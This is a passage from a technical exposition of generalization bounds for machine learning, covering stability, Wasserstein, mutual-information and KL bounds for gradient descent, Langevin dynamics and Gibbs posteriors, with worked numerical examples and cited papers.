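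The 2026 result also does not need the Lipschitz assumption. A smooth, non-negative loss can be steep only where it is large, because the norm of its gradient is at most √(2β × loss). If A is the expected training loss and r is the root-mean-square distance, choosing the best constant in the paper's conversion bounds the expected gap by √(2βA) r + βr²/2. With β = 1 and an expected training loss of 0.02, the factor √(2βA), which replaces L, is 0.2.

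### How large the Lipschitz constant can be

The bound of Hardt, Recht and Singer grows with L², because L limits both the update and the effect of the weights on the loss. The bound therefore depends on the units of the inputs. In logistic regression on images of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 255, an input vector can have length 7,140, so L is 7,140. At a step size of 0.01, the formula gives a bound of about a million, although this step size is also far above the limit 2/β. Dividing every input by 7,140 reduces L to 1.

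Rescaling the inputs doesn't solve the problem for a network with several layers, because the layers' weights multiply one another. Suppose a model with weights a and b predicts abx, and its loss is the absolute error. At x = 1 the gradient has length √(a² + b²). The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give identical predictions, but the gradient's length is about 1.4 at the first pair and 100 at the second. No finite L bounds the gradient for all weights. Restricting the weights to a bounded region gives a finite L, but it can be very large. If a model multiplies 20 weights, each between −2 and 2, the slope in a single weight can reach 2¹⁹, or about 520,000.

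Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length, which limits the updates but not the slope of the loss. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) find in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* that sensitivity bounds derived by formula are vacuous even for small networks.

The error rate is not Lipschitz, so a Wasserstein guarantee has to bound it indirectly, through cross-entropy. When a classifier picks the wrong label, it has given the right one a probability of at most ½, so its cross-entropy on that example is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The error rate on new data is therefore at most the expected cross-entropy divided by 0.69. If the training cross-entropy is 0.05 and the expected cross-entropy on new data is at most 0.02 higher, the expected error rate is at most about 10 per cent. This bound is on the error rate itself, and it can be loose, since the same model might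 make no mistakes on its training data and very few on new data.

### Certifying the dataset at hand

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker compute how much the loss could change for the dataset they have, rather than deriving a constant that holds for all datasets. Their program stores an interval for each weight. After every training step, the intervals contain all values that the weights could have taken if any k training examples had been replaced. Running a test example through the network with these intervals as weights gives an interval for the loss. The width of that interval is an upper bound on how much k replacements can change the loss on that example, and it requires no assumption about convexity, smoothness or L.

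The intervals must stay finite, and clipping ensures this. In a typical experiment, with gradients clipped at 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and 200 steps, no weight can move by more than 1 in total.

A certificate for one dataset is not enough to bound the expected gap, which is an average over datasets, and the observed one may be unusually stable. The program therefore also covers datasets further away. Let U_k be a certified limit on the replace-one sensitivity of every dataset that differs from the observed one in at most k examples. Then, with 95 per cent confidence,

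expected gap ≤ 3.85 × max over k of U_k e^(−k/√n)

With 500 training examples, the weight on U_k falls to about a third at k = 22. The factor 3.85 comes from relying on a single dataset and doesn't depend on n.

The experiments used small networks, usually with one hidden layer of 16 units. Some networks took simple data as input, such as handwritten digits reduced to 50 numbers each. Others took the outputs of a large frozen model, for example to detect hate speech from the internal representations of Gemma, Qwen or Llama. For models trained on 500 examples for 100 steps, certifying 100 values of k took between 2 and 3.5 seconds. The bounds were orders of magnitude smaller than other guaranteed bounds, but they became looser as the number of hidden layers rose from one to five, because interval arithmetic errors accumulate across layers. On a synthetic dataset, a rival method that estimates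 its constants numerically gave values consistently below the true gap, so they were not valid bounds.

The certified bounds cannot fall below a minimum, however, because the program estimates the average interval width from separate validation examples and adds a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 validation examples, 100 values of k and a further 5 per cent chance of failure, the margin makes the bound at least 7.5 per cent of the certified range of the loss. With the 500 validation examples of the hate-speech experiments, the minimum would be 15 per cent. The guarantee also concerns the average gap over datasets. The paper's version for the gap of the one trained model multiplies a certified sensitivity by about 56 when n is 500.

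### Adding noise to the finished weights

A small Wasserstein distance becomes a small TV distance if someone adds noise after training. Suppose each of the d final weights receives independent normal noise with standard deviation s. Two runs that ended δ apart then differ like two noisy averages with centres δ apart, so KL is δ²/(2s²) and TV is 2Φ(δ/(2s)) − 1, which is at most δ/(s√(2π)). Because TV and KL are convex, averaging over the shared random choices gives valid bounds for the full output distributions:

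TV ≤ W₁/(s√(2π)) and KL ≤ (average of δ²)/(2s²)

Bounding TV thus requires only the average distance, but bounding KL requires the average squared distance. In the shuffled pass over 50,000 examples, δ is at most 0.02, so we can bound both averages. With s = 0.1, TV is at most 0.08 and KL at most 0.02. The expected gap of the noisy model's error rate is then at most 0.08, and deriving this bound doesn't require cross-entropy.

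The increase in loss from the noise depends on the number of weights, d, because the noise moves the weight vector by about s√d. If the loss has curvature 1 in every direction near the trained weights, the noise raises the loss by ds²/2 on average. The table gives the distances when this increase is limited to 0.01 and δ is 0.02.

| Number of weights | Largest s | TV | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
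| 1 | 0.14 | 0.056 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0045 | 0.97 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0014 | almost 1 | 100 |

The TV bound is already useless with 1,000 weights. If the loss is flat in most directions, only the curved directions count towards d, and the noise can be larger.

To analyze gradient descent without added noise, one can bound the generalization gap of a hypothetical noisy version of the model, then add the amount by which the noise changes the training loss and the expected loss. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) prove in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that this common technique can fail completely, even when the noise level is chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution.

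### Convex problems on which information-based bounds fail

When the loss is convex and Lipschitz and the weights are confined to a ball of radius 1, well-tuned gradient descent comes within ε of the lowest possible expected loss with about 1/ε² examples, regardless of the number of weights. The question is whether mutual information can explain this guarantee.

In the construction of Haghifam and colleagues, each example z is a list of d fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the loss is

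ℓ(w, z) = Σ z(i)w(i)² + λ Σ z(i)w(i) + max(0, w(1), …, w(d))

with a tiny λ. Full-batch gradient descent starts at zero and takes 2n² steps of size 1/(n√(5n)). The number of weights is 1.5n² × 2ⁿ, so large that on some coordinates every training example has a 0. Only the last term of the loss affects those weights, and it moves each of them by one step size. On all other coordinates the first two terms keep the weight very close to zero.

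The theorem is about large n, but n = 20 gives an idea of the sizes. There are 629 million weights, and about 600 of them end up at distance 0.005 from zero. These correspond to the coordinates where all 20 training examples are 0. A fresh example is 0 on all 600 of these coordinates with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, so anyone who sees the weights can tell a training example from a fresh one almost without error.

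Conditional mutual information applies to a setup in which one draws n pairs of examples and trains on a randomly chosen member of each pair. Here one can recover almost all of these choices from the trained model, so the information is about n ln 2. The corresponding bound is √(8 ln 2) times the Lipschitz constant of 4, or about 9.4 for every n. Ordinary mutual information is larger, of order n³ or more.

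The true gap is small because the starting weights have a loss of 0 on every example, and training almost always ends within about 0.63/√n of them. With a Lipschitz constant of 4, no loss can then exceed 2.5/√n, on training data or new data. Ending this close to the start also limits W₁ between any two such output distributions to about 1.3/√n, so the Wasserstein bound falls at the right rate.

Adding noise to the final weights cannot make the information bounds useful. With 629 million weights, noise of 0.00004 per weight moves the weight vector by 1, which is the radius of the ball. The noise would have to be about a hundred times larger to hide the marked coordinates.

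TV also gives no useful bound here, as a different loss shows. This loss is 1 if an example has a 1 on any marked coordinate and 0 otherwise. It is 0 on all training examples and almost always 1 on new ones, so its generalization gap is close to 1. By Alabdulmohsin's theorem, the TV dependence is then also close to 1. No guarantee that covers every bounded loss can be small for this algorithm. The Wasserstein bound can be small because it excludes this loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 when a weight moves by a tiny amount.

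Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proves that every accurate algorithm has large mutual information with its training data on some problem. The proof uses the loss |w − z|², where each coordinate of z is ±1/√d, so the task amounts to estimating the biases of d coins. An estimate close to a coin's bias must be correlated with the tosses, which requires a minimum amount of information, and these amounts add up over the coins. If an algorithm needs m examples to come within ε of the best loss, its mutual information with those examples is at least of order d/(ε⁵m⁶) for some choice of biases, up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed m, this lower bound grows in proportion to d, while the true gap doesn't depend on d.

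If an algorithm sets a million weights by averaging 10,000 examples and adds enough noise to double its error, its output still carries about 0.35 nats of information per weight when the data are nearly fair coin flips, or 350,000 nats in total. The loss lies between 0 and 4, so Xu and Raginsky's bound with σ = 2 is about 17, which is larger than the maximum loss. Livni points out that noise strong enough to remove the information would also ruin the estimate.

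This failure comes partly from using only the range of the loss. For a fixed w, the coin flips in w·z mostly cancel, so the loss is sub-Gaussian with σ at most 2/√d, or 0.002. With this σ, the same bound is 0.017 and does not depend on d. Using the smaller σ requires knowing that the coordinates are independent, but the theorem rules out only bounds based on mutual information and the range alone.

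Livni left open whether conditional mutual information could do better. This quantity is at most n ln 2 whatever the number of weights, and an algorithm can lower it by ignoring most of its data. Training on only √n of n examples gives a guarantee of order n^(−1/4), compared with the achievable n^(−1/2). *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can substantially improve on this guarantee. For every algorithm that comes within ε of the best loss, some data distribution makes the conditional mutual information at least of order 1/ε². A good algorithm also needs about 1/ε² examples, and with that many the bound √(information/n) is a constant that doesn't shrink with ε. For ε = 0.01, about 10,000 examples are enough to learn, but the bound needs about 100 million to fall to 0.01. Strongly convex losses have the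 same problem with 1/ε in place of 1/ε², and measuring the information one example at a time doesn't help.

The proof also yields an attack that works on these problems. If an algorithm uses close to the minimum amount of data, an observer who sees the trained weights can identify a constant fraction of the training examples, while rarely mistaking a new example for one of them. Some memorisation is therefore unavoidable on these problems, and a small gap has to come from the shape of the loss. Wang and Mao propose a version of the information that conditions on the possible models instead of the pairs of examples. Attias and colleagues note that this version is related to uniform stability, the worst-case change in the loss, which Hardt, Recht and Singer bound directly.

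## Gradient descent with noise at every step

Noise added once, after training, has to hide the whole distance between two finished runs. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) instead adds a little noise to every update,

w ← w − αg(w) + σξ

where α is the step size, g(w) is the average gradient over the current batch, and every coordinate of ξ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Each dose of noise only has to hide the difference between two gradients, which is tiny when the batch is large.

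### The KL added at each step

Suppose two runs on neighbouring datasets have reached the same weights. Both use all n examples at every step, and no example's gradient is longer than L. The two average gradients differ in one example out of n, so they are at most 2L/n apart. The next weights then follow two normal distributions with equal variance, whose centres are at most s = 2αL/n apart, and

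KL per step ≤ s²/(2σ²) = 2α²L²/(n²σ²)

The history of the weights plays the same role as the transcript of noisy answers did earlier, so by the chain rule its KL divergence is the sum of the KL terms from the T steps. The final weights are part of that history, and post-processing never increases KL divergence, so the sum is also an upper bound on the KL divergence for the final weights.

With 50,000 examples, α = 0.01, L = 1 and σ = 0.001, the shift s is 4 × 10⁻⁷. σ is 2,500 times as large, so each step adds a KL of only 8 × 10⁻⁸. After 50,000 steps the total is 0.004, which limits the expected gap to about 0.045 for any loss between 0 and 1. The TV distance of a single step is about 0.00016, and summing it over 50,000 steps gives a bound of 8, which is vacuous because TV distance never exceeds 1.

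| Steps | Summed KL | Bound on the gap from KL | Summed TV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 0.0045 | 0.08 |
| 50,000 | 0.004 | 0.045 | 8 |
| 5 million | 0.4 | 0.45 | 800 |
| 25 million | 2 | 1 | 4,000 |

The derivation requires only that each example's gradient have length at most L. It doesn't assume convexity or smoothness, and the loss used to evaluate the model can differ from the training loss. Clipping each example's gradient at length L meets the requirement, so the bound also applies to deep networks.

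Smaller batches increase the total KL. With batches of 500, the changed example appears in one step out of a hundred, but its effect on that step is a hundred times as large. KL grows with the square of the shift, so that step contributes ten thousand times as much, and the total rises a hundredfold, to 0.4. This assumes that an observer knows which examples were in each batch. If each example enters each batch independently at random and nobody records the batches, the kind of accounting used for VaultGemma gives a total of at most about 0.008.

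*Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) applies the same chain rule but compares SGLD with a process that has the same starting weights and noise but no gradient, and so does not depend on the data. Each step then adds α²|g|²/(2σ²) to the KL, which depends on the whole gradient instead of a difference between two. With gradients of length 1, the example's total is 2.5 million. A bound of this type divides the KL by n, as Xu and Raginsky's does, but the resulting limit on the gap is still 5. If the typical gradient has length 0.01, the limit is 0.05. This comparison therefore suits runs that spend most of their time where the training loss is nearly flat.

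### Why the sum grows, and when the true KL stops

The chain rule applies to an observer who sees the weights after every step. A user of the model sees only the final weights, and whether these reveal less about the training data depends on how later steps change the differences that earlier steps created.

For the loss ⟨w, z⟩ + (γ/2)|w|² with γ = 0 and examples z of length at most 1, every step moves the weights by an amount that doesn't depend on where they are. After T steps, the centres of the two output distributions can be Ts apart, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of σ√T. At that separation, the KL between the final weights is Ts²/(2σ²). This equals the sum of the per-step KLs, so in this case the KL between the final weights does grow linearly with T.

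With γ = 0.01, each step also multiplies the weights by 0.9999, so old differences fade. The centres never get more than 0.004 apart, while the noise builds up to a standard deviation of about 0.07. The KL levels off at 0.0016. The sum passes that value after 20,000 steps and keeps rising, because it includes old differences even after they have faded.

This erasure is called contraction, and strong convexity guarantees it. If the loss is only convex and smooth, shared steps keep the distance from growing but may not shrink it, as in noise-free training. The KL still stays bounded, however long the run, if the algorithm projects the weights back onto a bounded set after every step. The bound then needs only the last m steps, because the two runs were at most the set's diameter D apart when those steps began. The noise in those steps has to cover D plus m new shifts of size s, and dividing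 this total evenly among them gives a KL bound of (D + ms)²/(2mσ²). The best choice, m = D/s, gives 2Ds/σ². For D = 1 this is 0.8, whereas the sum over all steps exceeds 0.8 after 10 million steps. *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025) develops an argument of this kind for random batches and for convex losses that are only weakly smooth. It uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that has KL as a limiting case.

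Deep networks have non-convex losses, so neither result covers them.

### Contraction without convexity

Two runs in different valleys of a non-convex loss may never meet if they share noise. Independent or carefully matched noise can bring them together, since each run has some chance of crossing to the other valley. The distributions over weights may therefore contract even when pairs of runs that share noise don't.

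Zhu and colleagues, in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use this to bound W₁. First they show that the W₁ between runs from two starting points shrinks like ρᵗ, with ρ below 1. Then they show that the weights don't diverge. Finally they show that the changed example's effect on one step is at most of order 1/n. The effects of successive steps form a geometric series, so their total is at most a constant times 1/((1 − ρ)n), however many steps are run.

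For strongly convex losses the first step is easy and needs no added noise. For non-convex ones the paper assumes *dissipativity*, meaning that for any two weight vectors w and w′ and any example,

⟨∇ℓ(w) − ∇ℓ(w′), w − w′⟩ ≥ m|w − w′|² − K

Setting K = 0 gives strong convexity. If K is positive, the loss can have any shape over short distances, provided that gradient descent pulls weights that are far apart towards each other. The noise must have finite variance and be able to reach every point, but it need not be normal.

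Without noise, dissipativity is not enough for a useful bound on how far apart the two runs end. Zhu and colleagues still get a bound that doesn't grow with time, but part of it doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. With m = 1 and K = 0.01, that part alone is about 0.14.

Some networks with one hidden layer are dissipative, as are strongly convex losses with a mild non-convex penalty, but deep networks in general are not. The smallest two-layer network, which predicts abx, is an example. With input 1 and target 1, its squared error is (ab − 1)². The weights (t + 1, t − 1) and (t − 1, t + 1) give the same prediction, but gradient descent moves them apart when t is large. The left-hand side of the condition is then −16(t² − 2), which eventually falls below the bound for any fixed m and K as t grows. Weight decay, which adds a penalty (λ/2)|w|² to the loss, raises the left-hand side by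 only 8λ, whatever the value of t.

A weaker version of dissipativity compares each weight vector only with the origin, and this small network satisfies it once weight decay is added. But the proofs also require gradients that change at a bounded rate, and here the curvature grows with the square of the weights. Confining the weights to a bounded region limits the curvature, but the resulting constants are very large.

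Even where the assumptions hold, the constants can make the bound too loose to use. For normal noise, the paper gives an explicit lower limit on the contraction rate. If the noise has standard deviation 0.001 per step and must move the weights across a region of radius 1, this limit is below e^(−1,000,000). The resulting bound does not depend on time and falls as 1/n, but no real dataset is large enough to make it informative.

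A strongly convex loss on the whole space cannot be Lipschitz, because its slope grows without limit. The bound therefore applies to a second, Lipschitz loss that scores the finished model, not to the training loss.

A *log-Sobolev inequality* plays the corresponding role for KL. Let π be the distribution that the noisy dynamics leave unchanged. The inequality holds with constant c if, for every distribution p, KL(p‖π) is at most 1/(2c) times the average squared gradient of ln(p/π) under p. In continuous time, the KL divergence of the current distribution from π then decays exponentially. Strongly convex losses satisfy the inequality with a good constant. Deep networks with a bounded loss and weight decay also formally satisfy it, but a standard argument guarantees only a constant that shrinks exponentially with the range of the loss divided by the noise level. In the running example, with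 a loss between 0 and 1, this dependence multiplies the constant by e^(−20,000).

### Bounds set by the temperature

That 20,000 comes from the *temperature* of the run, τ = σ²/(2α), which is 0.00005 here. The temperature sets the strength of the noise relative to the gradient. If the training loss curves upwards in d directions and the run has had time to settle, the noise raises the loss by about τ/2 per direction. The total increase is about 0.025 for 1,000 directions and 25 for a million.

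Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, found a bound that depends on the temperature but not on the training time, and that doesn't require the dynamics to converge. They study the continuous-time limit of small steps, with a full-batch gradient. Either the weights start normally distributed, with weight decay that matches that distribution, or they start uniformly distributed in a box and stay inside it.

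Call the starting distribution ν and the distribution of the weights at time t p_t. The unchanging distribution π has density proportional to ν(w)e^(−ℓ(w)/τ), where ℓ(w) is the training loss. (This is a Gibbs distribution.) The proof takes three lines. Splitting the logarithm gives

KL(p_t‖ν) = KL(p_t‖π) + E_{p_t}[ln(π/ν)]

Running the dynamics is a form of post-processing that leaves π as it is, so KL(p_t‖π) never rises above its starting value, KL(ν‖π). Physicists know a version of this fact as the second law of thermodynamics. Substituting the formula for π makes its unknown normalising constant cancel, and

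KL(p_t‖ν) ≤ (average loss at the start − average loss at time t)/τ

So the run can move away from its starting distribution only as far as its progress on the training loss pays for. No Lipschitz constant, dimension or contraction rate appears. Since ν doesn't depend on the data, the average of this KL is also an upper limit on the mutual information I(S;W), and Xu and Raginsky's theorem gives, for any evaluation loss between 0 and 1,

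expected gap ≤ √(average starting loss/(2nτ))

The paper's own version holds with high probability over the dataset, at the cost of a small extra term.

A two-class network that initially gives each class equal probability has a cross-entropy of about 0.69. With τ = 0.00005 and 50,000 examples, the temperature bound is then 0.37 for a run of any length, though strictly it covers only the continuous process. The summed KL gives a smaller value for the first 3.5 million steps and a larger one after that. Some of the earlier time-independent bounds that Harel and colleagues list for comparison contain the factor e^(4C/τ), where C bounds the loss. With C = 1 and the same τ, this factor is e^(80,000).

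The temperature bound does not depend on the data, so it holds equally for labels assigned by coin flips. Since the expected error on new coin flips is 50 per cent, the example's training error on them must average at least 13 per cent. Noise large enough to guarantee a small gap therefore prevents the network from memorising such labels. The noise might also prevent the network from learning, and the bound does not rule this out because it limits only the gap, not the test error. In a linear regression model, the noise does little harm when 1/τ is much larger than the number of weights, and the bound is useful when 1/τ is much smaller than n. A network with more weights than examples cannot satisfy both conditions, though many directions in its weight space may have too little effect on the loss to matter.

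In experiments on small two-class problems, including versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers), a suitable choice of temperature kept the training error plus the bound below 50 per cent. The paper describes the bounds as still not very tight. Real training takes finite steps, which change the stationary distribution, and the known corrections for this tend to bring back the dependence on dimension.

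Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, recover some of the dependence on data. Harel and colleagues use only the fact that KL(p_t‖π) doesn't rise. If a log-Sobolev inequality holds with constant c, it falls by a factor λ = e^(−2cτt), and

KL(p_t‖ν) ≤ λ × (starting loss/τ) + (1 − λ) × A

A is the area under the curve of π's average training loss plotted against 1/τ, from zero up to the value in use. The curve never rises, so A is at most the first bound. On real labels the loss drops quickly while the temperature is still high, which makes A small, but on random labels the loss drops slowly. The bounds for real and random labels can therefore be quite different even when low-temperature runs fit both almost perfectly.

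It is hard to turn this into a rigorous number for a network. According to the paper, c is impossible to estimate in practice, and even with c and the other unknown constant set to 1, the smallest network tested, with 392,500 weights, would need steps of about 10⁻⁷. The paper instead calibrates the bound. The true error on random two-class labels is known to be 50 per cent, so it finds the factor by which A must be multiplied for the bound to reach 50 per cent on those labels, and uses the same factor for the real labels. With 8,000 images and 1/τ at 64,000, the network's training error on random labels was about 10 per cent and the calibrated bound was correctly above 50. For real labels from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the bound was just above the test error. This is encouraging, but the calibration assumes that SGLD's errors affect both kinds of label in the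 same proportion, and the paper justifies that only in a simplified linear model.

### Heavy-tailed noise

Gradient noise in ordinary training can have occasional jumps far larger than a normal distribution would produce. A common model for this noise is the α-stable distribution. Its tail index, here called a to distinguish it from the step size, is 2 for normal noise. The variance is infinite when a is below 2, and the average size of a draw is also infinite when a is 1 or less.

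KL between two shifted copies of such a distribution can be finite, but except in special cases the density has no closed form, so it is awkward to track KL step by step. Wasserstein distance can be bounded without the density. If both runs receive the same jumps, the jumps cancel from the difference between them. If the changed example can alter the gradient only by a fixed amount, the tails don't affect the bound. But in regression the gradient difference grows with the size of the weights, so a large jump makes the next steps more sensitive to the changed example. The bound then depends on the average size of the weights, which is why these results need a above 1.

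In *Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, Dang, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) prove a W₁ bound of order 1/n that holds at all times for gradient descent with momentum in continuous time. They assume the weaker form of dissipativity and gradients that change at a bounded rate. For discrete steps of size α, the bound has an additional term proportional to α^(1/a), which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. With α = 0.01 and a = 1.5, this term is 0.046 times an unspecified constant.

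For quadratic losses, the bound with momentum is never smaller than the bound for plain gradient descent. These are only upper limits on the generalisation gap, and a larger limit doesn't imply a larger gap, so the experiments are stronger evidence. On synthetic regression data with 1,000 examples, plain gradient descent had the smaller gap in every setting tried. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained to perfect or nearly perfect training accuracy also did better on test data without momentum. But the gap with momentum shrank when the friction was lowered, which makes each gradient's influence last longer. More momentum therefore doesn't always worsen generalisation, and the researchers say they cannot yet explain the effect.

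Lei and colleagues found that momentum does only limited damage. They analyse the steps directly, without assuming a noise model or dissipativity, but they need convex losses. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) lists newer stability results for gradient descent with clipped or normalised gradients, which limit the damage a single jump can do.

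### Optimisers that people actually use

Few people train large networks with SGLD. Most use SGD or Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, and the only randomness comes from the starting weights and the batches. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, call the KL and mutual-information terms "essentially intractable" for these optimisers on deep networks. They add that nobody knows a usable bound on these terms, unlike for continuous Langevin dynamics.

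One can try to get round this by adding noise only in the analysis and including the resulting change in loss in the bound, a technique that Haghifam and colleagues showed can fail on convex problems. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier bound of this type on ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. As the batch size fell, the true gap shrank but the bound grew. The paper's improved bound also shifts the final weights, again only in the analysis, by an amount that may depend on the whole training run. The shift is mostly in directions where the loss is flat, so it removes information about the data while changing the loss little.

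The new bound is only slightly above the measured gap and follows it as the batch size changes. The information term is almost zero in these experiments, so the bound consists mainly of the difference between the shift's effect on the training loss and its effect on the loss on new data. Estimating that difference requires gradients on new data, here taken on held-out examples. Anyone with held-out examples can estimate the gap directly, so the bound is more useful for explaining generalisation than for certifying it. On the convex problems where information bounds fail, the same method gives the correct 1/√n rate. It shifts the weights until they carry no information about the example in question, then bounds the resulting change in loss by the Lipschitz constant times the distance moved, which is a stability argument.

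Leroux and colleagues recommend replacing the information term with a stability constant, as Tuci and colleagues do. (Two of Tuci's coauthors, Şimşekli and Dupuis, supervised the survey.) The constant β_n limits how much the loss on any example can change, per replaced training example, when one matches each checkpoint of a run with a suitable checkpoint of the run on the altered data. For any J that divides n, the largest expected gap along the run is at most 2Jβ_n plus a term that falls as 1/√J. If β_n is of order 1/n, the best J gives a rate of n^(−1/3). This is slower than the usual n^(−1/2), but one can try to measure every part of the bound.

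Tuci and colleagues measured sensitivity to the training data for two networks trained with Adam: a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and GraphSAGE, a network for graphs, on digits converted to graphs. They fine-tuned each trained network for 500 steps, replaced 50 training examples, repeated the fine-tuning and compared the losses on 500 held-out examples.

| Network | Estimated β_n | Largest measured gap | Bound |
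| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformer | 0.0002 to 0.0006 | 6.4 to 12.8% | 68 to 105% |
| GraphSAGE | 0.00006 to 0.0003 | 4.6 to 5.5% | 48 to 76% |

The ranges cover two learning rates and two batch sizes. The bounds are roughly ten times the measured gaps, and two of the eight exceed 100 per cent, which makes them vacuous for an error rate. Settings with a smaller β_n tended to have a smaller gap, so β_n is informative about the gap. But β_n is defined as the worst case over all datasets and all possible examples, whereas the experiment tried only one kind of replacement, five random seeds and 500 examples. The paper acknowledges that its estimate is optimistic, so the true bounds could be higher.

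## Drawing a model from a posterior distribution

Langevin dynamics leaves one distribution over models unchanged, and a long run can come close to sampling from it. An idealised learner skips the run and draws its model directly from that distribution,

p_S(w) = π(w) e^(−βL_S(w)) / Z_S

where L_S(w) is the average training loss of model w, π is a prior distribution chosen without looking at the data, β is the inverse of the temperature, and Z_S is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the *Gibbs posterior*. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an example, and β = n, it is the ordinary posterior of Bayesian statistics.

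### Replacing one example

For a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes L_S(w) by at most 1/n, so e^(−βL_S(w)) changes by a factor of at most e^(β/n). Z_S is the prior average of these terms, so it changes by at most the same factor. The logarithm of the ratio between the two output probabilities is therefore never more than 2β/n from zero. That is pure differential privacy with ε = 2β/n, and the TV formula for pure privacy gives

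TV ≤ (e^(2β/n) − 1)/(e^(2β/n) + 1)

With n = 10,000 and β = 1,000, TV is at most about 0.10. With β = n, it is at most about 0.76.

These limits are up to twice as large as they need to be. Z_S is the same for every model, so a change in it moves all the log-ratios up or down together. The log-ratios of any two models can therefore differ by at most 2β/n, so one cannot be +2β/n while another is −2β/n. *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) introduces this property as "range-bounded" and proves it for the exponential mechanism, which is the name for the Gibbs posterior in privacy research. The property lowers the TV limit to (e^(β/n) − 1)/(e^(β/n) + 1), or 0.05 and 0.46 in the two cases. Some learners reach this limit. Suppose two models have equal prior probability and equal total loss on the other n − 1 examples, and the replacement reverses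 which model has the lower loss on the remaining example. At β = n, the probability of the first model then drops from 0.73 to 0.27.

The KL limit improves even more. By a result in *Unbounded Differentially Private Quantile and Maximum Estimation* (2023), KL is at most (2β/n)²/8 = β²/(2n²). This is 0.005 for β = 1,000 and 0.5 for β = n, compared with 0.02 and 1.52 from the general formula for pure privacy.

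### Fit against smoothness

At β = 0 the learner ignores its data, and as β grows it concentrates on the models with the lowest training loss. For any β in between, the Gibbs posterior minimises

average training loss + KL(output distribution‖π)/β

over all possible output distributions. This property limits how badly it can fit. Suppose that, for every dataset, a fraction p of the prior's probability lies on models with training loss at most a. Sampling from the prior restricted to those models would give a KL divergence of ln(1/p). The Gibbs posterior does at least as well on the sum, so its average training loss is at most a + ln(1/p)/β. The table adds this excess to the TV limit on the gap, for n = 10,000 and p = 0.001.

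| β | Training loss above a, at most | Expected gap, at most | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.005 | 0.074 |
| 372 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.050 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For a large neural network, good models can make up a far smaller fraction of the prior. If p were e^(−5,000), reducing the excess to 0.1 would require β = 50,000, and the limit on the gap would then be 0.99. No value of β gives a useful guarantee in that case.

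These limits, like the temperature bound for Langevin dynamics, are the same for real and random labels. The bound of Maurer and colleagues does depend on the labels, through A, the area under the curve of average training loss against β. If the drawn model has no training error, then with probability 1 − δ its expected loss on new data is at most 2(A + ln(2√n/δ))/n. With 8,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a training loss that averages 0.1 up to β = 1,000 and is zero afterwards gives A = 100 and a bound of 0.027. A training loss that stays at 0.5 up to β = 4,000 before dropping to zero gives A = 2,000 and a bound of 0.50.

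With real labels on two-class MNIST, the training error fell from 50 per cent to 17 per cent at β = 500 and 10 per cent at β = 1,000. On the full ten-class dataset, the calibrated bound was 24.7 per cent for a fully connected network with a test error of 3.4 per cent, and 20.3 per cent for a convolutional network with a test error of 1.8 per cent. The best certificates for networks trained specifically to have low bounds were 31.6 and 21.7 per cent, but those do not rely on a calibration assumption.

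### The exact gap

For this learner, one can replace the inequality with an equation. Let S′ be S with a fresh draw z′ in place of zᵢ. Taking logarithms of the two densities gives

ln p_S(w) − ln p_S′(w) = (β/n)[ℓ(w, z′) − ℓ(w, zᵢ)] + ln Z_S′ − ln Z_S

Now draw w from p_S and average over everything random. The left-hand side becomes the average KL divergence between the output distributions on S and S′. On the right, the two constants cancel, because S and S′ have the same distribution. The model w has trained on zᵢ but not on z′, so the average difference in loss, taken over all positions i, is the expected gap. Hence

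expected gap = (n/β) × average KL

Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2016) proved this for β = n in *On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms*. They call an algorithm on-average KL-private with parameter ε if the KL divergence between its output distributions on a random dataset and on the same dataset with one example randomly replaced is at most ε on average. A Gibbs posterior with β = n has this property exactly when its expected gap is at most ε. The loss does not have to be bounded, sub-Gaussian or Lipschitz, as long as the averages exist.

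There is also a version for the dataset as a whole. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, prove that

expected gap = [I(S;W) + L(S;W)]/β

L(S;W) is the *lautum information* ("mutual" spelled backwards), which is the KL divergence that defines mutual information, with its two distributions swapped. The sum of the mutual information and the lautum information is the symmetrised KL information. This formula holds even if the training examples are not independent.

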